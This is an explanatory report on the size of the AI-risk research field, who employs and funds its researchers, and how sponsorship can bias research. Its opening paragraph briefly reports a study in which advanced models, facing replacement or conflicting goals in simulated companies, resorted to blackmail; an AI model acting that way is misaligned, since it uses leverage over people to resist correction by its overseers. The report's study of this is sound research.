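# Who employs and funds AI-risk researchers, and whether it affects their independence

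## Who works on AI risk, and how many are they?

AI-risk research, which most of its practitioners call AI safety research, studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from criminals using an AI system to automate a cyberattack to a system that pursues aims its makers never intended and that they can no longer correct. Technical researchers work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer) and evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour). In one project, fellows at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 advanced models access to email and sensitive information in simulated companies, and confronted them with replacement or conflicting goals. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail.

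The rest of the field is non-technical and covers research on laws, standards and international agreements, as well as advocacy for them. Neither the technical nor the non-technical part has a clear boundary. AI-risk research is closely related to work on factual errors, fairness and ordinary software security, and the same person may do both in one week. Much of the disagreement about the field's size comes from how much of this related work each estimate includes.

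### Four kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have their own safety teams. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Besides a salary, their staff commonly hold equity (shares or share options), which rises and falls in value with the company.

AI-risk researchers at universities usually work in small groups around one professor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2016, is a somewhat larger example.

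Nonprofits rely on grants and donations, and a large part of that money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025). One of these nonprofits, MATS, trains newcomers to the field. MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) advertises a ten-week program, mainly in Berkeley or London, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits.

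Government institutes are the newest kind. The UK AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023, tests advanced models on behalf of the British state.

A conflict of interest exists when a person's money, job or relationships could sway a judgment that others trust them to make. An Anthropic researcher who holds Anthropic equity and assesses an Anthropic model has a conflict of interest, even if the equity doesn't affect the assessment. Conflicts can also arise outside the companies, such as when a nonprofit depends on one donor or a doctoral student hopes for a company job.

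### The count of September 2025

The most detailed public head count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. The author's corrected figures are 604 active FTEs in 67 organisations on the technical side and 500 FTEs in 49 on the non-technical side, or about 1,100 in total. The first version gave 620 in 68 and 489 in 45, which adds up to about the same total.

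*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, an earlier post by the same author, put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022. Little data existed before then, and the figure in circulation, about 300 people in all, relied on AI Watch, a public database. A reader complained in a comment on the post that the database left out whole organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

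For the 2025 count, the author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and drew on a list from Ryan Kidd of MATS. The author then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications before choosing a number. The author calls this choice an intuitive guess, which is why so many entries are round numbers.

The rows of the corrected technical table add up to 629 FTEs. Three are for groups whose technical work ended in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (10), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (10) and a New York University alignment group (5). Subtracting those 25 leaves the 604. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also appears in the non-technical table, as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs. The correction came about partly because a reader noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit, had two rows, one with 10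 FTEs and one with 40. It now has one row with 30. That is 20 fewer in total, a bigger change than the number of FTEs the table lists for OpenAI's whole technical safety staff.

The post does not sort the rows by kind of employer, but the names allow it:

| Employer | Rows counted (FTEs) | Total | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20; David Krueger 15; David Bau 12; CHAI 10; MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group 10; Sharon Li 10; Yaodong Yang 10; Jacob Steinhardt 9; Vincent Conitzer 8; Dawn Song 5; Tegmark Group 5; Harvard student team 5; Scott Niekum 4; He He 4; Shi Feng 3 | 130 | 22% |
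| Frontier AI companies | Anthropic 40; Google DeepMind 30; OpenAI 15; Meta 5 | 90 | 15% |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute 50; the British research agency ARIA 1 | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, smaller firms, individuals | All other active rows | 333 | 55% |

A few of these placements are judgment calls. The Harvard team consists of students, and Roman Yampolskiy, a professor whom the post lists as an individual with 1 FTE, could just as well go under universities. Reclassifying either would not change the shares much. As a share of the original total of 620, universities make up 21% and frontier companies a little under 15%.

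By this count, more than half of the technical field works at nonprofits and small firms. The largest of these are METR (31), a nonprofit that tests AI models, Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29), an interpretability start-up. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest employer in the table. Governments account for a larger share of the non-technical field. The European AI Office has 50 FTEs, the UK institute 25 and its US counterpart 10, which together make up 85 of the 489 FTEs listed in the non-technical table. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 each in that table, and Anthropic is not listed.

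### What the count leaves out

A CHAI researcher commented that the post's total measures the number of people at organisations that brand themselves as AI safety organisations. Many academics do the same work without the label, and many Chinese groups are missing, including some that use the label. The table gives CHAI 10 FTEs, but the researcher put the true technical figure at about 18. The author accepted the main point and described the total as a proxy for the size of the field.

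The count also includes some overcounting. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. One of the centre's staff wrote that it covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks of advanced AI, which would make the figure about 6. The CHAI researcher agreed that there was some overcounting but expected the undercounting to be larger.

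Another commenter estimated the size of the undercount. The 2025 post gives more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2022 post gave fewer than 50 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that if each new edition adds people whom earlier ones missed, the current edition is probably missing people too. Based on the past revisions, the commenter suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the true number of technical researchers in 2025 between 900 and 1,200.

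The inference is only partly sound. The author gave two reasons for the higher historical figures. The first, that the new list includes more organisations, supports the commenter. The second is a change in the model. In 2022 the author assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size; in 2025 the author assigned each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind is therefore listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This change inflates the historical figures but is not evidence that the present count leaves people out.

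The same shortcut distorts the growth rates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits an exponential curve to its data and estimates that technical FTEs grew 21% a year. The counts for the early years are too high, so the curve probably understates growth. Comparing the two published totals, 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, gives about 26% a year, but this is too high because some of the increase comes from the later list being more complete.

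Conference papers offer a rough outside check. A language model that read titles and abstracts identified 9 AI safety papers among those accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count had already reached 999 with one of the three conferences still to come. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a detectable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The method misses some ties, and many of these papers are narrow technical work by people who might not call themselves AI-risk researchers. Still, the share with ties is low enough to support the CHAI researcher's view that a list of dedicated organisations captures a shrinking part of the people who do the work.

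### How many work inside the companies?

A second count, for the companies, is far higher. In March 2026, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems (Olson, 2026). The column, which also ran in the Indian newspaper Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is at most 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

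The companies had declined to give Olson any numbers, so the London firm Glass.ai estimated them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but did not offer better ones, and xAI did not answer. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which said the estimate "materially understates" the number of people working to reduce risk because safety is part of the job in all its key teams.

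The published figures for Anthropic are 40 FTEs in September 2025 and 119 people in March 2026. The company says the number is larger but does not state it. Hiring in the six months between the two counts explains some of the threefold gap, but most of it must come from differences in what each estimator counted.

The 2025 post counts teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and estimates their size from published research agendas and papers. It excludes people who spend, for example, two days a week on safety, and its author conceded that there could be many of them. Even under this narrow definition, the counts may be low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, while the table lists 30.

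Glass.ai counted a much wider range of people. It looked for those who align models with human values, keep systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It included staff with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people in bug bounty schemes, who are rewarded for reporting flaws and need not be employees. But a search of public pages misses anyone without a public profile. Olson calls the result a rough approximation.

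A count of researchers also doesn't show how safety work is divided inside the companies. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety research and safety implementation are separate jobs at frontier companies. Researchers try out new methods, and implementers build them into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill the implementation jobs largely from their existing engineers. These implementers fall outside the 2025 post's definition and may or may not show up in a LinkedIn search, but they would certainly be among the people Anthropic had in mind.

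The 3.4% could also mislead because the 11,000 includes everybody on the payroll. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Those are vacancies rather than existing staff, but if a company hires salespeople quickly, its safety percentage will fall even if no safety researcher leaves. If half of the 11,000 worked in research and engineering (the real share is not public), the safety staff would be about 7% of that half. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* attempts a different measure, the share of the companies' published research that concerns safety.

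The frontier companies' share of the field depends on which definition is used. The 2025 table lists 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which together with Meta's 5 make up 15% of the technical total. Replacing the 85 with Glass.ai's figure of 373 raises the total to 892 and the companies' share to 42%. That overstates their share, since it applies a generous definition to the companies and a strict one to everybody else, but the 15% is very likely too low. Until the companies publish figures, the fraction of AI-risk researchers they employ can't be narrowed much beyond that range.

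### Newcomers and movers

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole-field count in 2026. If technical staff had kept growing at 21%, there would have been about 730 FTEs by September. Data from the training programmes suggest that the number of people trying to enter the field has grown much faster.

These programmes, mostly known as fellowships, pay newcomers to do a research project under an experienced mentor for a few months. An April 2026 estimate, based partly on unpublished data, puts the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships during the year at 2,000 to 2,500. A rougher guess for governance and policy programmes is in the mid-hundreds. Many of the research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

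The 2,000 fellows a year can't be compared directly with the roughly 600 technical FTEs, because the first figure counts people, however briefly they stay. A fellow who stays for three months is a quarter of an FTE, so a year's intake amounts to perhaps 500 to 625 FTEs. Some fellows also count more than once. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which follows 647 alumni of nine fellowships through their LinkedIn profiles, finds that 21.5% of them did at least one other fellowship.

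According to *Applying to MATS*, the nonprofit MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and has now moved to three cohorts a year. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows into its own four-month programme since early 2025. Mentors there pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor.

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. The LinkedIn study found the same share across the nine programmes it covers, and that most of those who stayed in the field work at nonprofits. It presents both results as rough indications only. The profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn, so the true share may well be lower.

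Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of Anthropic's programme joined the company full time to work on AI safety. If past cohorts make up most of the 200, that is roughly 60 or 70 people, more than the 40 FTEs listed in the 2025 table for the company's entire technical safety staff.

For the others, entering the field is difficult. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed have too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they hire almost only people who need little supervision. The most important part of an application is a recommendation from a researcher who has worked with the candidate and whom the employer already trusts. Many of the mentors who could write one, at MATS as well as at Anthropic, are company staff. A newcomer's prospects can therefore depend on the good opinion of someone at a frontier company, even if the newcomer has never been employed there.

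Established academics are also moving to AI companies. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) reported in June that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left their university posts for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to Google DeepMind. Median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim suggests that access may tempt academics even more than the money, because much of what a researcher would want to study happens inside the companies, where outsiders can't see it.

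## How can an employer or funder change research without anyone lying?

A philosopher who leaves a university for Google DeepMind can keep doing honest work and still lose some independence. How much depends on the kind of independence, and a researcher can have one kind without another. Agenda independence is the freedom to choose which questions to study. Publication independence is the freedom to publish results without approval from an employer, a funder or the organisation under study. Personal independence means having no income, investment or job prospects that depend on the conclusion.

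In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let 17 academics study how the two platforms affected that year's US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta, which gave them a good measure of personal independence. They also had publication independence, because Meta could not censor findings and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Their agenda independence was weaker. The project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that Meta could reject a design on legal, privacy or practical grounds and did not let the academics invent new platform features to test. Wagner, who spent more than 500 hours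 observing the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission", whereas Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence".

Some Google DeepMind scientists seem to have been freer to choose their research questions than to publish their results. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that the laboratory had begun vetting papers more strictly. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company reportedly held back work in which Google's own models performed worse.

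An author can also have a financial conflict of interest when no company funds the study. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* surveyed 509 clinical trials. Non-profits alone funded 244 of them, so presumably no company could stop those results from being published. In 8 of the 244, an author declared personal fees as a conflict of interest.

These researchers' positions could affect what the public learned without any of them lying. An employer or funder can influence research at six points, from choosing the researcher to interpreting the result.

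### Who gets hired or funded

Suppose cardiologists honestly disagree about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeat. A manufacturer can change the field's findings without interfering in anyone's work, by funding only the cardiologists whose methods tend to show that the drugs are safe. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), a perspective article that draws on the history of tobacco, oil and medicine, reports that something like this happened with anti-arrhythmic drugs. The scientists with company money often became prominent because of it, and prominent scientists become the editors and reviewers who judge everybody else's work.

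The same four researchers then looked for signs of selection in their own field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traced ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X among 1,210 researchers who wrote 295 papers in leading journals. It counted each year in which a company funded or collaborated with an author. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of those years, and those who had written six or more of the papers almost always had a tie.

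Companies may prefer the most capable scientists, which would produce the same concentration. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing researchers' beliefs and methods before they received the money, ideally including those of rejected applicants.

### Which questions get assigned

A company can also fund research that is true and useful but draws attention away from its own products. Coca-Cola funded extensive work on the link between obesity and a sedentary life, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies have similarly drawn attention to what users do and away from how the companies design their products.

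Later data from Bak-Coleman and colleagues partly fit this. Papers on the sharing of misinformation, many of them experiments with false headlines, had more company ties than expected if ties were spread evenly, and papers on the dynamics of platforms had fewer. The other three topics, which included mental health, showed no clear difference in either direction. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the money caused these differences.

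*Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* describes funders' priorities as the first of several filters on research, since projects that don't match them are less likely to begin. This effect is hard to prove because a study that nobody starts leaves no manuscript. Comparing the topics of tied and independent researchers gives a first indication. A list of the projects staff proposed, showing which ones managers approved, would be much better evidence.

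### Who gets data, models and computing power

Outside researchers can study only what they can get access to. To study AI, they need things such as unreleased models, internal test records and enough computing power to run experiments. To study social media, they mostly need data about users, and the companies decide who gets it.

In a project with the nonprofit Center for Open Science, under way in 2025, Meta was to give four laboratories data about teenage users. The laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that content bordering on eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories could miss a harm of this kind even if their work were flawless.

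Access can go wrong without any such restriction. Researchers in Social Science One, an earlier Meta programme, waited almost two years for a dataset. Several papers had been published before anyone noticed that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who describe both cases, see no indication that Meta did this on purpose. Useful evidence would include a record of who asked for what and who received it, and whether findings change when somebody repeats the analysis with complete data.

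### Which results come out

A company can distort the public record by choosing which honest studies to publish, as an example with invented numbers shows. The company's researchers carry out 100 studies of its products, and 50 of them find a problem. The company publishes 90% of the reassuring studies, which makes 45, and 45% of the alarming ones, which makes 22.5 on average. One third of the 67.5 published studies then report a problem, although half of all the studies found one.

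A reader could check every published study and find nothing wrong. Someone who knew the two rates could correct the distortion, since 22.5 divided by 0.45 and 45 divided by 0.9 both give 50, but outsiders rarely know them. Publishing more studies does not help if the ratio between the rates stays the same. With rates of 20% and 10%, the public record would be much smaller but still show a problem in one third of studies.

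AI companies show signs of such a filter, though the evidence comes largely from anonymous accounts. Four people told Wired that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team left as frustration grew over the company's reluctance to publish unfavourable findings, as Landymore summarises in *Closed Book*. Google DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding that work would hardly make Google look better, but the public would still hear of fewer flaws.

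The same question now arises for embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose staff work inside a company. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

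A list of all the studies a company began, drawn up before anyone knew the results, would reveal the filter. Without one, outsiders depend on leaks. Facebook employees published a study of one measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. But according to the 2025 perspective, there was no known published Facebook research on measures that had failed, though the company has presumably tried some.

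### What people decide not to say

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer the academics' questions truthfully and precisely but would be unlikely to volunteer anything. One academic team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether the researcher had kept quiet on purpose or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

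People outside a company have reasons for caution too. A researcher who depends on a platform's official data service may hesitate to publish work based on data collected without permission, for fear of losing access. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the nonprofit used such data to report a rise in hate speech on the platform.

It is hard to detect what researchers leave unsaid, but one could compare researchers' answers in anonymous surveys with what they say publicly under their own names, or compare what the same people say before and after they leave an employer.

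### Financial stakes that colour judgment

Money can affect researchers' judgments even when they believe they are being neutral, and research requires many judgments. For example, researchers must decide which results count as statistically significant. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect, and usually call the result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Meta's researchers used a threshold of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In the 2020 election project, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. The team then corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and treated the effect as not significant.

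Bak-Coleman and colleagues present this as a double standard. But the correction is good practice when a team tests many outcomes, and the academics in that project had taken no money from Meta. The case shows how much room researchers have for judgment, but it provides little evidence about how a financial stake affects that judgment.

The effect of an author's shares is hard to separate from everything else a company does when it pays for a trial. In the survey of 509 trials, 81 had an author who owned shares. For-profit organisations had funded 74 of those entirely, and the other 7 had mixed funding. None of the 244 trials with purely non-profit funding had an author who owned shares. A cleaner test would be to give the same anonymous results to researchers with and without shares and compare their conclusions. Another would be to follow researchers before and after they sell their shares.

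### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring sponsorship bias, the tendency for research to favour whoever paid for it. The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

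Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

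Ordinary study quality did not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often (a ratio of 0.83), as one would expect if interests affect interpretation.

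To test whether companies simply pay for trials of better drugs, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. With other funding, Effexor did better in one of three trials. Across more than 500 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. Companies do test better drugs and pick weaker competitors to test them against, but the 49% is the difference after accounting for both. The result comes mainly from antidepressants; for antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

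Most of this gap seems to come from unpublished trials. Dosage, trial length, patients' age and other recorded features of the trials explained about 4% of it, though that estimate is very uncertain. When Oostrom added estimates for missing trials, the gap shrank by 50% to 90%, depending on how many trials were assumed missing. The gap also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other transparency rules changed in the same years, so registration may not account for the whole decrease. Missing trials would help explain why Lundh and colleagues found so little wrong with the sponsored studies, because a quality check on published papers cannot detect unpublished trials.

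More recent figures show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding and in 80% of 106 with mixed funding. Successful trials are probably overrepresented among highly cited ones, and the comparison does not control for which drug was tested.

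### Why technology is harder to check than medicine

A university can obtain Prozac and run its own trial, but nobody outside Meta can change how Facebook ranks posts for a million users. The 2025 perspective centres on this difference. A drug company has to decide to collect evidence about harm, while a platform company records its users' behaviour as part of its daily business. The platform company is therefore often the first able to notice a problem, and its scientists generally need permission to publish what they find.

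Medicine's safeguards are also weaker in technology research. Journals do not usually require researchers to register their studies. They also routinely waive ethics review for company experiments that a university could not run without it, so independent researchers cannot repeat those experiments. Registration would probably achieve less than in medicine, because a company can look at data it already holds before it registers a study. The 2020 election project registered its plans, but Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and the journals' reviewers did not know about them when they assessed the papers.

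Disclosure is also poor. In the 2026 data, 49% of the papers had company ties recent enough for the journals' rules to require disclosure, but only 20% made any tie visible. The 49% is probably too low, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors.

Nearly all the examples in the perspective come from social media. AI is easier for outsiders to study in one respect, because anyone can question a released model, publish the answers and let others repeat the test. But companies keep their training data, internal test results and unreleased models to themselves, so the comparison with social media holds for those.

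### Is a conflict of interest evidence against a claim?

People often reply that a conflict of interest does not make a claim false, and they are right when others can check the claim. If an Anthropic researcher reports that a model resorts to blackmail in a simulated company, and outsiders get the same result from the same test, the researcher's shares in Anthropic no longer matter. Company money also pays for good work. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* points out that in some areas it may be the only money available. Wagner judged the Meta studies trustworthy but advised against using the partnership as a model.

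The reply is much weaker when nobody else can check the claim, or when a reader draws a conclusion from many studies at once. In the illustration above, every published study is correct, but a reader who concludes from them that the company's researchers usually find no problem is wrong. The conflict of interest is a reason to ask about the 32.5 unpublished studies, 27.5 of which found a problem, but not a reason to doubt any of the 67.5 published ones.

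A conflict of interest doesn't justify ignoring the research either. Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would cut a sponsored psychiatric drug's measured advantage over the other drugs in its trial by about half, which leaves about half of the advantage intact. The right correction for AI research could be larger or smaller.

The same reasoning applies to funders with nothing to sell. A donor who believes AI is extremely dangerous can fund researchers who already agree, and a nonprofit that depends on that donor may hesitate to publish a reassuring result. If half of the nonprofit's studies again found a problem, and it published 90% of those but only 45% of the reassuring ones, two thirds of its published studies would show a problem.

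## Who pays for work outside the companies, and does their money tilt the field?

Only a few donors are large enough to have that kind of influence over AI-risk research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles 13 funders and estimates what each gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026. Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public view, is one of the 13. The table gives the bulletin's estimates as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

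| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
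| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
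| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total, and Longview came second with 11%. Coefficient's giving more than doubles in 2026, but its share falls to 54% because the OpenAI Foundation has started to fund AI safety and several smaller funders are growing even faster.

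### How far to trust the sums

Manifund arrived at $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The list for work on transformative AI comes to $324.3 million. The other $85 million is for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it probably has little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient's share would be 69% using that figure and 67% using $324.3 million.

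Coefficient's own figure for 2026 is higher than Manifund's. Manifund's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, which normally include pandemics. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to its AI portfolio alone, and had committed another $150 million to biosecurity by September. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI work, as much as in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so grantees can spend less than the committed total in 2026.

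Coefficient's public grant lists are also incomplete, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how much is missing. They leave out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving.

Several of the other rows are rough. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare and other causes. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it raised and granted more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even if all of that were counted in 2025, Coefficient's share would still be 69%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is more reliable, since its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an almost identical $34.92 million. About $29 million of that appears to have gone to AI.

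The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The table leaves out governments and companies, which also pay for research, much of it at universities. But none of the corrections to the 2025 figures brings Coefficient's share of the philanthropic money below two thirds on its own.

The money is even more concentrated when counted by person instead of by organisation. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The couple therefore supplied roughly four fifths. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and has offered about $5 million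 for the first round of Lightcone Commons. A nonprofit that Coefficient turns down may well find that the next funder it approaches is also distributing Moskovitz's money.

This dependence mostly affects dedicated nonprofits. Most of the 2026 conference papers in the count described earlier had no detectable tie to a safety organisation or funder, and many of the people who wrote them may never have applied to any funder in the table.

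### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient's staff find most of their AI grantees through their own research, so a researcher usually has to come to their attention to be funded. The organisation also runs open calls, for example for training programmes and events. A staff member called the grant investigator assesses a project and recommends a sum. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person.

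Coefficient simplified this process because its leaders think AI with enormous effects on society may arrive within a few years. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The money was to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute where mathematicians can work on AI safety.

Each investigator influences where a lot of money goes. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams, which is about $23 million each if they commit $1 billion in a year. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient told applicants that they would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Two people can therefore approve more than the yearly budget of most organisations in the field.

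Coefficient's staff also influence what grantees plan to do. They encourage successful groups to ask for more money. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, recently received a recommendation for more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI received $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. Through Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, Coefficient is looking for founders to build organisations it wants to exist, and it automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

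None of these steps gives Coefficient a say over a grantee's results, so grantees can keep their publication independence. Their agenda independence is harder to protect. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warned in the letter against the common trap of funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He still wants staff to take more ownership of problems, and admits that the two aims are in tension.

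Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then have them tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. Such conflicts are common in a small field. Berger disclosed in a footnote to the letter that his wife had become a research manager at MATS, which Coefficient has funded since 2019. The policy does not cover the donors, who have the largest financial interests.

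### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves most of the assessment to people who do not work for its donors. It began in 2019 as a way for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to get advice on giving. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve part-time evaluators, called recommenders, in three tracks named Main, Fairness and Freedom. They estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant. The final amounts combine these estimates with the donors' own numbers, and the donors decide what to pay.

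Most applicants must first win a quick grant from a separate group of about 40 people, known as speculators, who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give. A quick grant guarantees a place in the next main round, and over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one.

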